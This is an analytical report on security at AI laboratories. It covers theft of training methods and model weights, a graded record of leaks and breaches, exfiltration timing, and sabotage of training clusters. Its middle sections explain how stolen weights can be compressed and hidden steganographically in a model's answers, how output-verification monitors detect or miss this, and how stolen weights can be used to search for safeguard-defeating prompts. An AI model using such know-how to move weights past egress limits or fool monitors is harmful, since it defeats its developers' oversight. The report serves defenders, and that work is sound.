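A stolen model is a single product, whereas a better training method can improve every model that the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that this makes some insights more valuable strategically than any one model. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that reduces the computing needed by a factor of:

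2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8.

If a rival company were a year behind in its methods and planned a $500 million training run, stealing the missing methods could let it get the same result for about $180 million. It would save $320 million and could make similar savings on later runs. A real theft would probably save less, because much of a year's progress is published and no single document contains the rest.

An insight's value also depends on who has it. A thief without accelerators, data and skilled engineers could not use a training method, but could sell it to someone who has them. Methods for improving a finished model require fewer resources, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a small team could apply them cheaply to an open-weight model. Some insights lose their value within weeks because other laboratories find the same idea, while others remain useful for years.

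DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed in early 2025 how far good methods can make up for fewer chips. Its models competed with leading American ones on several tests, apparently with about a tenth of the computing used to train them. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Insights are also harder to protect than weights. At RAND's second security level, a laboratory must keep its weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks on employees' devices, but that rule wouldn't work for methods that researchers use every day. Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Participants in the RAND workshop said that someone could have learned the central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, by overhearing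 a phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, six of which they added to the earlier work on weights. The additions include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning secrets from former employees, and drawing information out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation (elicitation). The 20 experts they consulted worried most about spies who get secrets through people. The experts also judged that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, faulty settings and careless former employees. These are opinions rather than counts of attacks, but Mandiant's cloud investigations also traced most intrusions to people and logins.

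A laboratory's own AI tools can leak insights too. A coding assistant that can read every project may show a researcher a method from a project they don't have permission to see.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At RAND's second security level for protecting insights, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third level adds formal lists of who may know what, and the fourth uses encryption to separate the groups' files. At the fifth, nobody can belong to two of the most secret groups, staff work only at approved sites, and some may have to live there. The experts agreed that compartments were needed but disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth their drawbacks. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects, and the strictest rules would prevent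 them from doing so.

### The case that weight theft is overrated

Stolen weights lose some of their value quickly. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so a thief who spends half a year on an operation may end up with a model that has already been replaced. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the closed ones. A criminal who wants help with phishing can download one legally and remove its safeguards as easily as those of a stolen model.

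A thief would also need enough chips to run a stolen model. Most of the organisations that can run Kimi K3 have substantial computing infrastructure, although *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* mentions that some developers have run it on groups of consumer GPUs. A company that wanted to sell a stolen model to the public would need far more chips, and could be sued if the original developer recognised the model from its answers.

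A rival company can also use distillation, which doesn't require breaking in. It trains its own model on another model's answers, which it can collect through ordinary customer accounts. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. According to Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft*, they allegedly used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 per account, low enough for many of the accounts to look like ordinary busy customers. Google has reported similar attempts by companies around the world.

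Distillation works better if the imitator can also collect reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers. Developers often hide these traces for that reason. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's system for shortening long conversations. The flaw let researchers at Xint move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made imitation cheaper.

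### Who would still want the weights

Except for the shortage of chips, these arguments are much weaker for an unreleased model. Such a model has not started to go out of date, is further ahead of the open-weight models, and cannot be copied through public customer accounts. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to about 40 large technology companies so that they could fix security flaws before attackers found them. An intelligence service that had stolen the weights then would have had the same head start as those companies, and could have used the model to break into many systems by the autumn, even if it was out of date by then.

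States are also less likely to be short of chips to run a stolen model. An intelligence service does not have to serve millions of customers, so the single server in the example above may be enough to start with. The service can also use the model in secret, so lawsuits are little threat.

Stealing the weights gives a thief more than distillation does. The thief gets the exact model, can continue training it, and may be able to work out some of the methods used to make it. The thief can also use the weights to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, then try those prompts on the version the developer still sells. Because the thief runs their own copy, nobody can close their account or limit the number of questions they ask it.

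The lead of closed models over open ones may be small partly because of distillation. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, is among the companies that Anthropic accused of the practice. If American laboratories block such copying, open-weight models may fall further behind, and the weights of closed models would become more attractive to steal.

People therefore probably overrate the risk that ordinary criminals will steal weights to run a model, since free models do most of what they need. Theft by a capable state is a more serious danger, especially before the model is released. A criminal gang could still profit from stolen weights by threatening to publish them.

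### The record so far

The evidence for the cases below ranges from a jury's verdict to a threat on a criminal website. "Proved" means that a court or published technical evidence established the main facts, and "admitted" means that the victim confirmed them. "Reported" means that the case relies on journalists' sources, and "claimed" means that it relies on the word of someone with an interest in the matter.

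| Case | What got out | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, after release to approved researchers | Proved |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model, through a customer | Admitted |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Designs for AI chips and clusters | Proved |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | Reported |
| Former xAI engineer, 2025 | Alleged trade secrets about the model Grok | Claimed |
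| Anthropic's Claude Code, 2026 | About 500,000 lines of program code, by accident | Admitted |
| Mythos, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Reported |
| Distillation of Claude, 2026 | Millions of answers | Claimed |
| ShadowRay, 2023–25 | Computing time, passwords and tokens | Proved |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | Unknown, if anything | Claimed |

No theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts. That still appears to be true in early December 2026, as no credible public report of such a theft has come out since.

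However, weights have leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, because the developer had already given the weights to someone else. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every outside organisation that has a copy.

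#### Insights and insiders

The best-documented theft from an AI company was at Google, whose data centres have some of the strongest published defences. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, mostly in 2022 and 2023, while working with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one machine for training.

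Prosecutors said that Ding copied text from the company's files into a note-taking program on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at an office in the United States while Ding was in China. Google discovered the earlier uploads only after it learned at the end of 2023 that Ding had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese start-up. Titan chips and biometric checks protected the data centre throughout, but Ding had legitimate access to the information and could take it from an office.

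The New York Times reported in July 2024, citing two unnamed people, that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The intruder took details from a forum where employees discussed new AI designs, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. According to the newspaper, executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data was involved and they thought the intruder was a private individual.

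In August 2025 xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued a former engineer for allegedly copying secrets about its model Grok before leaving for OpenAI. The lawsuit gives only xAI's account, so this case is much less certain than Ding's.

Companies can also lose know-how by accident. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records that Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error. The code revealed some proprietary methods and internal plans, but it did not contain the weights of the Claude models, which run on Anthropic's side.

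#### Suppliers and access to models

In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a system for the company's outside suppliers, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was investigating. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed where the model was. Its members could send requests to the model but, as far as is publicly known, did not get its weights. Anthropic could therefore end their access, which it could not have done if they had stolen a copy.

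Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* links that guess to information from a breach at Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models. The extortion group Lapsus$ had entered Mercor through a compromised open-source tool, LiteLLM, and allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. Much of the data concerned job candidates, and the total does not show how much was valuable. But Mercor also handles data from AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. A laboratory that guards its training data well can still lose some of it through a supplier that helps produce it.

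#### Stolen computing time

There is strong evidence that criminals have repeatedly hijacked AI computing. Besides carrying out the ShadowRay campaigns, thieves have used stolen cloud logins to run commercial AI models at the victims' expense. The security company Sysdig described this method in 2024, named it "LLMjacking", and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The operator of the agent that attacked Perplexity had the same aim.

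Computing time attracts criminals because they can use it or resell it straight away. The victim has a fair chance of noticing slower jobs or an unexpected bill, so the record probably includes a larger share of these thefts than of quiet copying.

#### The claim against Nvidia

On 18 November 2026 a ransomware group called The Gentlemen added Nvidia to its extortion website and started a countdown of about ten days. Matthews (2026) reports in *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* that the group gave no sample files or screenshots and did not say what it had taken. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the security publication Cybernews, said the group had previously exaggerated its attacks, named the wrong victims and reused old data. He expected the data to be misattributed or the breach to be small.

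*Nvidia investigates ransomware claims as hackers threaten leak* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Nvidia said it was investigating an incident that might have affected a partner, and that it had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 23 November that the investigation was still going on. The countdown was due to end around 28 November, and there has been no credible public report since then that the group has released Nvidia files. An assessor should not count this as a theft, but the absence of leaked files does not prove that nothing happened, because victims sometimes pay to prevent a leak.

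In 2022 Lapsus$ leaked information linked to more than 71,000 Nvidia employees, and Nvidia confirmed that the intruder had taken staff credentials and proprietary information. The leak included two expired certificates for signing software, which other criminals used to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. Data centre operators rely on Nvidia's signatures when they install drivers and firmware, so a serious breach at the company could endanger clusters that the attackers had never entered.

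### Why silence is weak evidence

Some victims never learn of a theft. Intruders as patient as the Brickstorm group can stay in a laboratory's network for longer than it keeps its logs, so the laboratory could search its records in good faith and find no sign of them.

Some victims know about a theft but don't disclose it. Many American breach notification laws concern personal data, so a private company that loses only trade secrets may have no duty to tell the public. The press reported the OpenAI intrusion more than a year after it happened. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep quiet, because disclosure might lead the developer to fix the weakness the state had used.

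Silence still counts for something, and how much depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor first puts the chance of a past theft at 20 per cent. If the public would hear of 90 per cent of such thefts, silence should reduce that estimate to:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2 per cent.

If the public would hear of only 25 per cent of them, the estimate falls much less:

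(0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16 per cent.

The first calculation fits criminals better, because they tend to publish what they steal or demand money for it. If they had stolen a frontier model, it would probably have appeared online by now, as LLaMA did. The second calculation fits espionage better, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no foreign intelligence service already has a copy of somebody's model.

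An assessor can get better evidence by asking a laboratory, in confidence, for its own list of incidents and its logs of who has read the weights. If the logs go back only 90 days, the laboratory cannot rule out an earlier theft.

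## How long it takes to copy a model out of a data centre

Ninety days of logs might cover a whole theft or only its last weeks, depending on how fast the thief can send data out. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, at 16 bits each:

1 trillion × 16 bits = 16 trillion bits = 2 terabytes.

At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for one server in a data centre, copying it takes:

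16 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes.

Copying a 2-terabyte model at 1 megabit a second, which is slow even for a home connection, takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Depending on the connection speed, an intruder who reached the weights with a stolen login could finish before anyone looked at the first alarm, or still be sending data six months later.

### Why a large file helps the defender

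A slow connection does little to protect most secrets, because they are small. At 1 megabit a second, a thief can copy out a 50-kilobyte design document in under half a second and a gigabyte of source code in a little over two hours. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early proposal from February 2024, argues that model weights are large enough for a limit on uploads to protect them. If a data centre sends out less data in total than the weights contain, nobody can steal the whole model over the network, even with full control of the servers.

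IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" partly because nobody can memorise terabytes or read them out over the phone. It lists three ways to send them out over a connection: the main network, the management network, and covert channels, which carry information through something not designed to carry it, such as the timing of messages. A covert channel of 100 bits a second would take more than 5,000 years to carry the 2-terabyte model, but under three seconds to carry the 256-bit key to an encrypted checkpoint.

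### Time and the chance of detection

A thief can partly overcome a slow connection by compressing the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this helps. In its scenario, the attacker already controls a server that answers users' requests, and the defender inspects all outgoing traffic. The attacker therefore hides the stolen data inside the model's ordinary answers, a technique called steganography, and sends those answers to accounts the attacker also controls.

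The time needed, in days, is:

T = M ÷ (k × R)

M is the model's size in bits, R is the number of hidden bits the attacker can send per day, and k is the compression factor, so k is 16 if the file shrinks 16-fold. (Brown and colleagues define their compression ratio as a reduction but then multiply by it, which is why they enter 32-fold compression as 1/32. Dividing by k gives the same answer.) If defenders have a chance p of noticing on any given day, the attacker's chance of finishing first is:

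(1 − p)^T

Suppose that p is 1 per cent and the thief can secretly send out 1 megabit a second. Copying the trillion-parameter model without compression takes 185 days, and the thief succeeds about 16 per cent of the time. With 16-fold compression, copying takes 11.6 days and the thief succeeds about 89 per cent of the time.

Brown and colleagues also made estimates for a model roughly the size of GPT-4, which they put at 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed that the attacker uses up to 200,000 accounts a day, hides data in a tenth of what each account receives, and faces a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection. Their assumptions lead to these results:

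| What an average user receives each day | Time, uncompressed | Chance of success | Time, compressed 32-fold | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | over 99% |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99% | 4.4 hours | over 99% |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99% | 7 minutes | over 99% |

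The text row corresponds to a hidden data rate of about 56 kilobits a second, the speed of an old dial-up modem. The type of output matters more than compression. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft 51-fold. But the one-tenth figure comes from research on hiding data in text, and applying it to video is a guess. The server that holds the language model also doesn't have to produce the video. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating that server from the systems that make speech and pictures, so that little besides text has to leave it.

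Running 200,000 false accounts every day for six months would be a large operation in itself. With 2,000 accounts, the text-only theft would take about 51 years even after 32-fold compression.

### What the compression experiments found

A thief can compress a model much more heavily than a company would, because the thief can repair the damage later. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, so they need the compressed version to work as it is.

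Brown and colleagues divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns, then did the same with the remaining error. A thief would need to send only the lists, the position of each match in its list and some scaling factors. After rebuilding the weights, the researchers trained the model further to repair it. They tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

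| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) | 16 | none | 56.5 (original) |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 16 | none | 70.5 (original) |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The headline result is for the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14. The difference hardly matters in the example above, because at 14-fold compression the theft would take about 13 days instead of 11.6 and succeed 87 per cent of the time.

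Repairing the smaller model took a billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), about 0.014 per cent of the 7 trillion used to train it originally. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that scored no better than guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights. Exam scores may understate the damage, though, because on ordinary web text the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token typically fell by about a third.

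The larger model did worse. At 11-fold compression, its score fell below that of the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download. The larger model received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller one got, so it's unclear whether it was harder to compress or just needed more repair.

The most alarming figure in the paper, 160-fold compression of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3-70B, is an extrapolation. Brown and colleagues found that the compressed weights stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per parameter, but they did not have the resources to test the resulting model fully. Small errors in the weights can add up to large errors in the answers, and neither model in the table kept its score when compressed more than 14-fold.

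Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than those in the table. They may be easier to compress, since the error fell as model size increased within one family, the Pythia series. But people value frontier models for abilities such as writing software over many hours, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure and which heavy compression might damage first. Some developers already run their models at 8 or 4 bits per parameter. In the example, a 4-bit file would take 46 days to copy instead of 185, and 14-fold compression would then shorten the time only by a further factor of 3.5.

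A defender can reasonably plan for a thief to shrink the 2-terabyte model to about 125 gigabytes before copying it out, and treat anything much smaller as possible but unproven.

### Testing the assumptions

Brown and colleagues assume that the daily chance of detection, p, stays the same however much data the attacker sends. If that were true, the attacker should send everything as fast as possible. In practice, large transfers are easier to notice. If p instead rises in proportion to speed, sending twice as fast halves the number of days, T, but doubles the daily risk, so the chance of success, roughly e^(−pT), barely changes. Sending a smaller file would still improve the attacker's chances. Compression is therefore a concern whether or not p is constant, although the exact percentages depend on that assumption.

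Mandiant's investigations offer a rough check on p, the daily chance of discovery. The median time before espionage was discovered was 122 days, which would correspond to a daily chance of about 0.57 per cent. At that rate, the 185-day theft would succeed 35 per cent of the time and the 11.6-day theft 94 per cent. The GPT-4 estimate uses 0.1 per cent, which implies a median of almost two years and is more favourable to the attacker. Neither value is reliable for the theft of weights. Mandiant's figure excludes undiscovered intrusions, and most of its cases probably didn't involve sending out terabytes. The estimates also leave out the risk that compressing the weights, which the attacker would have to do on the victim's own servers, could give the theft away.

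Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) points out that weights must leave a data centre either through the internet connection or physically, for instance on a hard drive carried out of the front door. Brown and colleagues leave insiders with drives out of their analysis. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second could copy the whole 2-terabyte model in 33 minutes, and limits on network traffic wouldn't slow it down. To prevent such theft, Redwood Research suggests a building with one entrance, scanners for everyone who leaves, and maintenance crews of five who watch one another.

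A site used only for training does not serve the public, so thieves cannot hide stolen data in answers to users, and the operator can limit outbound data much more strictly without harming customers. But such sites still send checkpoints to storage elsewhere and results to researchers. If fast fibre links the site to other data centres for a shared training run, the connection legitimately carries large amounts of data out of the site, and the weights are only as safe as the least protected site on the link.

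### Limits on outgoing data

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that it had installed "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which can block traffic leaving its systems if unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. It said that setting limits also forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which made it better at detecting other problems. The safeguards described in the announcement mainly target sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The announcement gives no rates, so an assessor would need current figures from the company.

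If a laboratory wants the theft of the 2-terabyte model to take at least a year, it must limit the attacker to about 507 kilobits a second, or 32 kilobits a second if the attacker can compress the model 16-fold. The whole service can send data faster than this only if the operator is confident that the attacker can't use most of that capacity.

Redwood Research hoped that useful output would be smaller than the weights. It imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on earth, for a total of 800 trillion tokens. If each token took 0.1 bits to send, all the books would come to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

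The proposal's assumptions about model size and output compression now look optimistic. Kimi K3 fills only 1.5 terabytes, and Redwood Research's own small experiment compressed output to less than 1 bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. Suppose a 2-terabyte model writes 200 trillion tokens in six months, in line with the proposal's other estimate of future use. At 1 bit per token, its output would fill 25 terabytes, more than 12 times the size of the weights. An attacker who could use 8 per cent of that traffic could copy out the whole model, and one who compressed the weights 16-fold would need only 0.5 per cent.

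Ryan Greenblatt, who made the proposal, gave a 25 per cent chance that the proposed limits could cheaply prevent anyone from taking the weights without defeating the building's physical security. He gave a 60 per cent chance that serious work on them would at least provide a useful line of defence.

Compressing the model's answers would allow tighter limits on outgoing data. The operator can put a copy of a smaller, less valuable model on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict the same next token, so the inner side needs to send only enough information to correct the predictions. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without changing a word. When the model first rewrote its answer more briefly, the compressed version was about 3 per cent of the original size.

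Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. Anthropic's small model Haiku tries a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, which the larger Opus answers before Haiku tries again. On the easier tests, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had failed and Opus could solve, and on the harder ones, 7 to 38 per cent. But most of the improvement seems to come from reconsidering the problem. In a programming test, Haiku solved 38 per cent of these problems with Opus's answers and 36 per cent when it answered its own questions. Both sides must also run the small model identically, because a tiny numerical difference between their machines can garble everything that follows.

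Stricter limits also constrain training. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the industry task force on the highest level of protection, calls for hardware that physically cannot send data out faster than a set rate. This cap should hold even if every other defence fails. According to the draft, it works only if the weights are much larger than the output that must leave, and laboratories where they aren't need other controls. Anything too large for the cap would travel on encrypted drives.

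The draft would keep each protected area within one building, with no direct network link to the others. Training across several sites might then be impossible, or might require something like a daily delivery of drives instead of a data exchange at every training step. A laboratory that has just connected its data centres with fibre would lose much of the benefit.

### Checking that answers are genuine

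Output verification looks for data hidden in a model's answers. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible token and then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can calculate which token an uncompromised server would have picked. An attacker who is hiding data must sometimes pick a different one.

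Servers that have not been tampered with also occasionally choose different tokens, because of small rounding errors. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that these errors left the choice uncertain for only about 2 per cent of tokens. By flagging choices that rounding errors were unlikely to explain, they could limit hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers of one 30-billion-parameter model. A thief would then need at least 200 times as long, so stealing a 1-terabyte model might take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the weights 16-fold, however, would cut the 200 days to about 13.

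Checking takes fairly little compute, because a model can read a finished answer in one pass, typically with three to ten times the throughput of writing it, and the operator can check a random sample. It is harder to provide a checking server that the intruder doesn't also control. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a separate system, possibly almost disconnected from the rest, and say that their method can't protect weights on its own. It detects hidden data but doesn't stop the data from leaving unless the operator holds answers back until they pass.

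False alarms are a bigger problem than the low rate per token implies. If a rule wrongly flags one honest token in 10,000, about 5 per cent of 500-token answers will contain a false alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the 2025 rule as an alarm that sounds at the first token it classes as dangerous. The alarm sounded on nearly every run of honest traffic and completely missed the simpler of their two attacks. This test is a little harsh, because the 2025 paper did not specify how operators should combine evidence from many tokens.

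Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score across answers. The score rises when a server produces an unexpected token in a place where rounding errors rarely change the result. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 per cent, as long as ordinary traffic still resembles the traffic used to set up the test.

This method caught every simulated attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only where honest servers often disagree. On one model, the method always caught such a thief at about 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On another, it never did so within 250 answers, even at the slightly faster rate of 0.03 bits per token. The method did badly on two of the four models, including that one, and both use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network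 processes each token. Four models are too few to show that the design was the cause, but an operator would need to test the method on its own models.

At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the 2-terabyte model after 16-fold compression would take about 33 trillion tokens of output, a sixth of the 200 trillion in the earlier example. Output verification can therefore make stealing weights through a model's answers very slow, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key at the same rate would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers.

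Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers on verification and the one on compressing answers. Few people have done this research, and no independent group has yet tested the methods on a frontier service.

### Watermarks and other changes to the weights

A watermark in the weights can help investigators trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues encoded the time and place of a copy as a 128-bit message and embedded it by slightly changing many weights in one layer. This took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. They could still read the whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

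They didn't test whether a thief could remove the watermark deliberately. The training they tested it against was also much lighter than the billion-token training they used to repair a compressed model, and they reported no test of whether the watermark survives compression. A thief who used their method to compress and repair a stolen model might therefore erase the watermark by accident. Investigators also need the stolen weights to read the watermark's message, so a watermark could have helped Mistral trace its leaked model to a particular customer but wouldn't help trace a copy that an intelligence service kept to itself.

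Brown and colleagues tried two ways of making the weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would add about a day to the 11.6-day theft. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. A thief can undo much of this with standard mathematics. In their test, recovering one layer was easy, but the whole model at once was much harder.

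### Fewer copies and the management network

Extra copies of the weights weaken a limit on outgoing data. If each server may send 1 megabit a second, copying the 2-terabyte model from one server takes 185 days. A thief who controls 1,000 servers with copies can take a different piece from each and finish in about four and a half hours. An operator therefore has to limit the total data leaving every site that holds a copy, including research copies, backups and old checkpoints, and keep the number of such sites small.

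Better hardware may eventually make models harder to copy. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth among the field's most important priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. The rankings reflect opinions, and the module is a proposal for researchers to design and build.

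A limit on the main network achieves little if an intruder can send the weights through the management network. SecurityWeek reports that Lava Labs lists an insecure management plane among the top ten risks to AI data centres. Over a management connection of 1 gigabit a second, the 2-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours to copy. Since this network normally carries little data, an operator can set a low limit and investigate any traffic above it without disturbing users or training.

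Thiergart and colleagues require regular exfiltration tests. An assessor can ask for a test of each exit, using a harmless file of about 125 gigabytes, and record how much of the file gets out and how long the security team takes to notice.

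## How a training cluster could be sabotaged

A saboteur may only need to break a pump or change a few lines of code. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this, because a saboteur, unlike a thief who wants a frontier model, doesn't have to move many gigabytes out of the data centre.

What the staff notice depends on what the saboteur wants to achieve.

| Aim | What the staff notice | How they recover |
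|---|---|---|
| Stop the cluster | The run halts at once | Repair the damage and resume from a checkpoint |
| Waste its time | More crashes, slower work, a model that learns badly | Find the cause, which may look like faulty hardware |
| Corrupt the model | Nothing, or slightly odd test results | Return to a clean checkpoint, if they can tell which ones are clean |

### Why training is fragile, and why it usually survives

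Because the accelerators in a training job work in step, one slow or failed machine can hold up thousands of others, and this happens constantly without any saboteur. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that a run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would expect:

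419 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 47 interruptions a day.

A saboteur who added two or three more would be hard to notice.

Meta's cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training. Automatic tools handled nearly all the interruptions, typically by replacing the faulty machine and resuming from a checkpoint. Google's first report on the Gemini models, in 2023, described keeping extra copies of the model's state in the memory of other machines, so that a replacement could start almost immediately. This helped to raise the share of time spent on useful training from 85 to 97 per cent. But copies in memory vanish if the whole site loses power, so a laboratory also needs checkpoints on disk, some of them in another building.

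Engineers designed these measures for accidents, which mostly affect one machine at a time. A saboteur can choose which machines to attack and when, and can damage the checkpoints first. For example, an intruder who took over the baseboard management controllers could disable thousands of servers at once and leave no spares to replace them.

A second site protects against the loss of a whole building only if it has enough suitable accelerators. The laboratory can copy its checkpoints there in advance, but keeping spare accelerators idle is expensive.

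### What sabotage costs

Suppose that a cluster has 100,000 accelerators and each would rent for $3 an hour. Every day without useful work wastes:

100,000 × $3 × 24 = $7.2 million.

That is $300,000 an hour. Rental prices vary with the chip and the market (the earlier example of a halted run assumed $2), and the other figures here would change in proportion.

If the cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, a visible crash destroys at most an hour's work. With six hours for repairs, the loss is:

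(1 + 6) × $300,000 = $2.1 million.

A saboteur could do more damage by slowing the cluster by 5 per cent. A run that should take 90 days would take almost 95, and the extra time would cost about $34 million. The engineers might blame the delay on a bad batch of network cables.

Now suppose that someone corrupts the model and the staff discover it after 20 days. If they have to discard everything since then, they lose:

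20 × $7.2 million = $144 million.

This is nearly 70 times the cost of the crash, not counting the time spent investigating. The loss could be larger if the laboratory had deleted its older checkpoints, because the run might have to restart from the beginning. It could also be much smaller, since some damage may disappear with further training.

Engineers can find the last clean checkpoint by testing the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. Five tests are enough for 20 daily checkpoints. This works only if the test reveals the corruption. If the model misbehaves only when it receives a secret signal, every checkpoint may pass.

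Keeping old checkpoints for longer makes recovery easier but leaves more copies to steal. An assessor should ask how far back the laboratory could roll a training run, who can delete the old copies, and when staff last restored a run from one.

### Power, cooling and parts

Some of the equipment a cluster needs belongs to companies the laboratory does not control. The repair times below are rough judgements and depend heavily on whether anyone has a spare.

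| Dependency | Effect of losing it | Possible repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Outside electricity | The run stops unless batteries and generators take over | Hours for a tripped line, years for a large transformer with no spare |
| Cooling | Chips slow down or shut off within minutes | Hours for a pump, months for major equipment |
| Building controls | Staff run the site by hand or shut it down | Days or weeks, if they have clean copies of the software |
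| Fibre between sites | Joint training stops, though each site still works | Hours or days |

Cooling matters more for AI than for ordinary computing because AI racks produce more heat. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. A rack of AI accelerators draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and anything above 100 requires liquid cooling. Older data centres must be rebuilt to house such racks, so a laboratory that loses its cluster cannot simply move the surviving machines to the nearest empty data hall.

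*Securing the Stack* (2026), a study by the think tank American Security Project, reports that the controllers for power, cooling and fire suppression come from a small group of suppliers, so a single flaw could affect many sites. The largest sites can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, often from a municipal utility with few IT staff. Some newer sites recirculate their cooling water and need much less.

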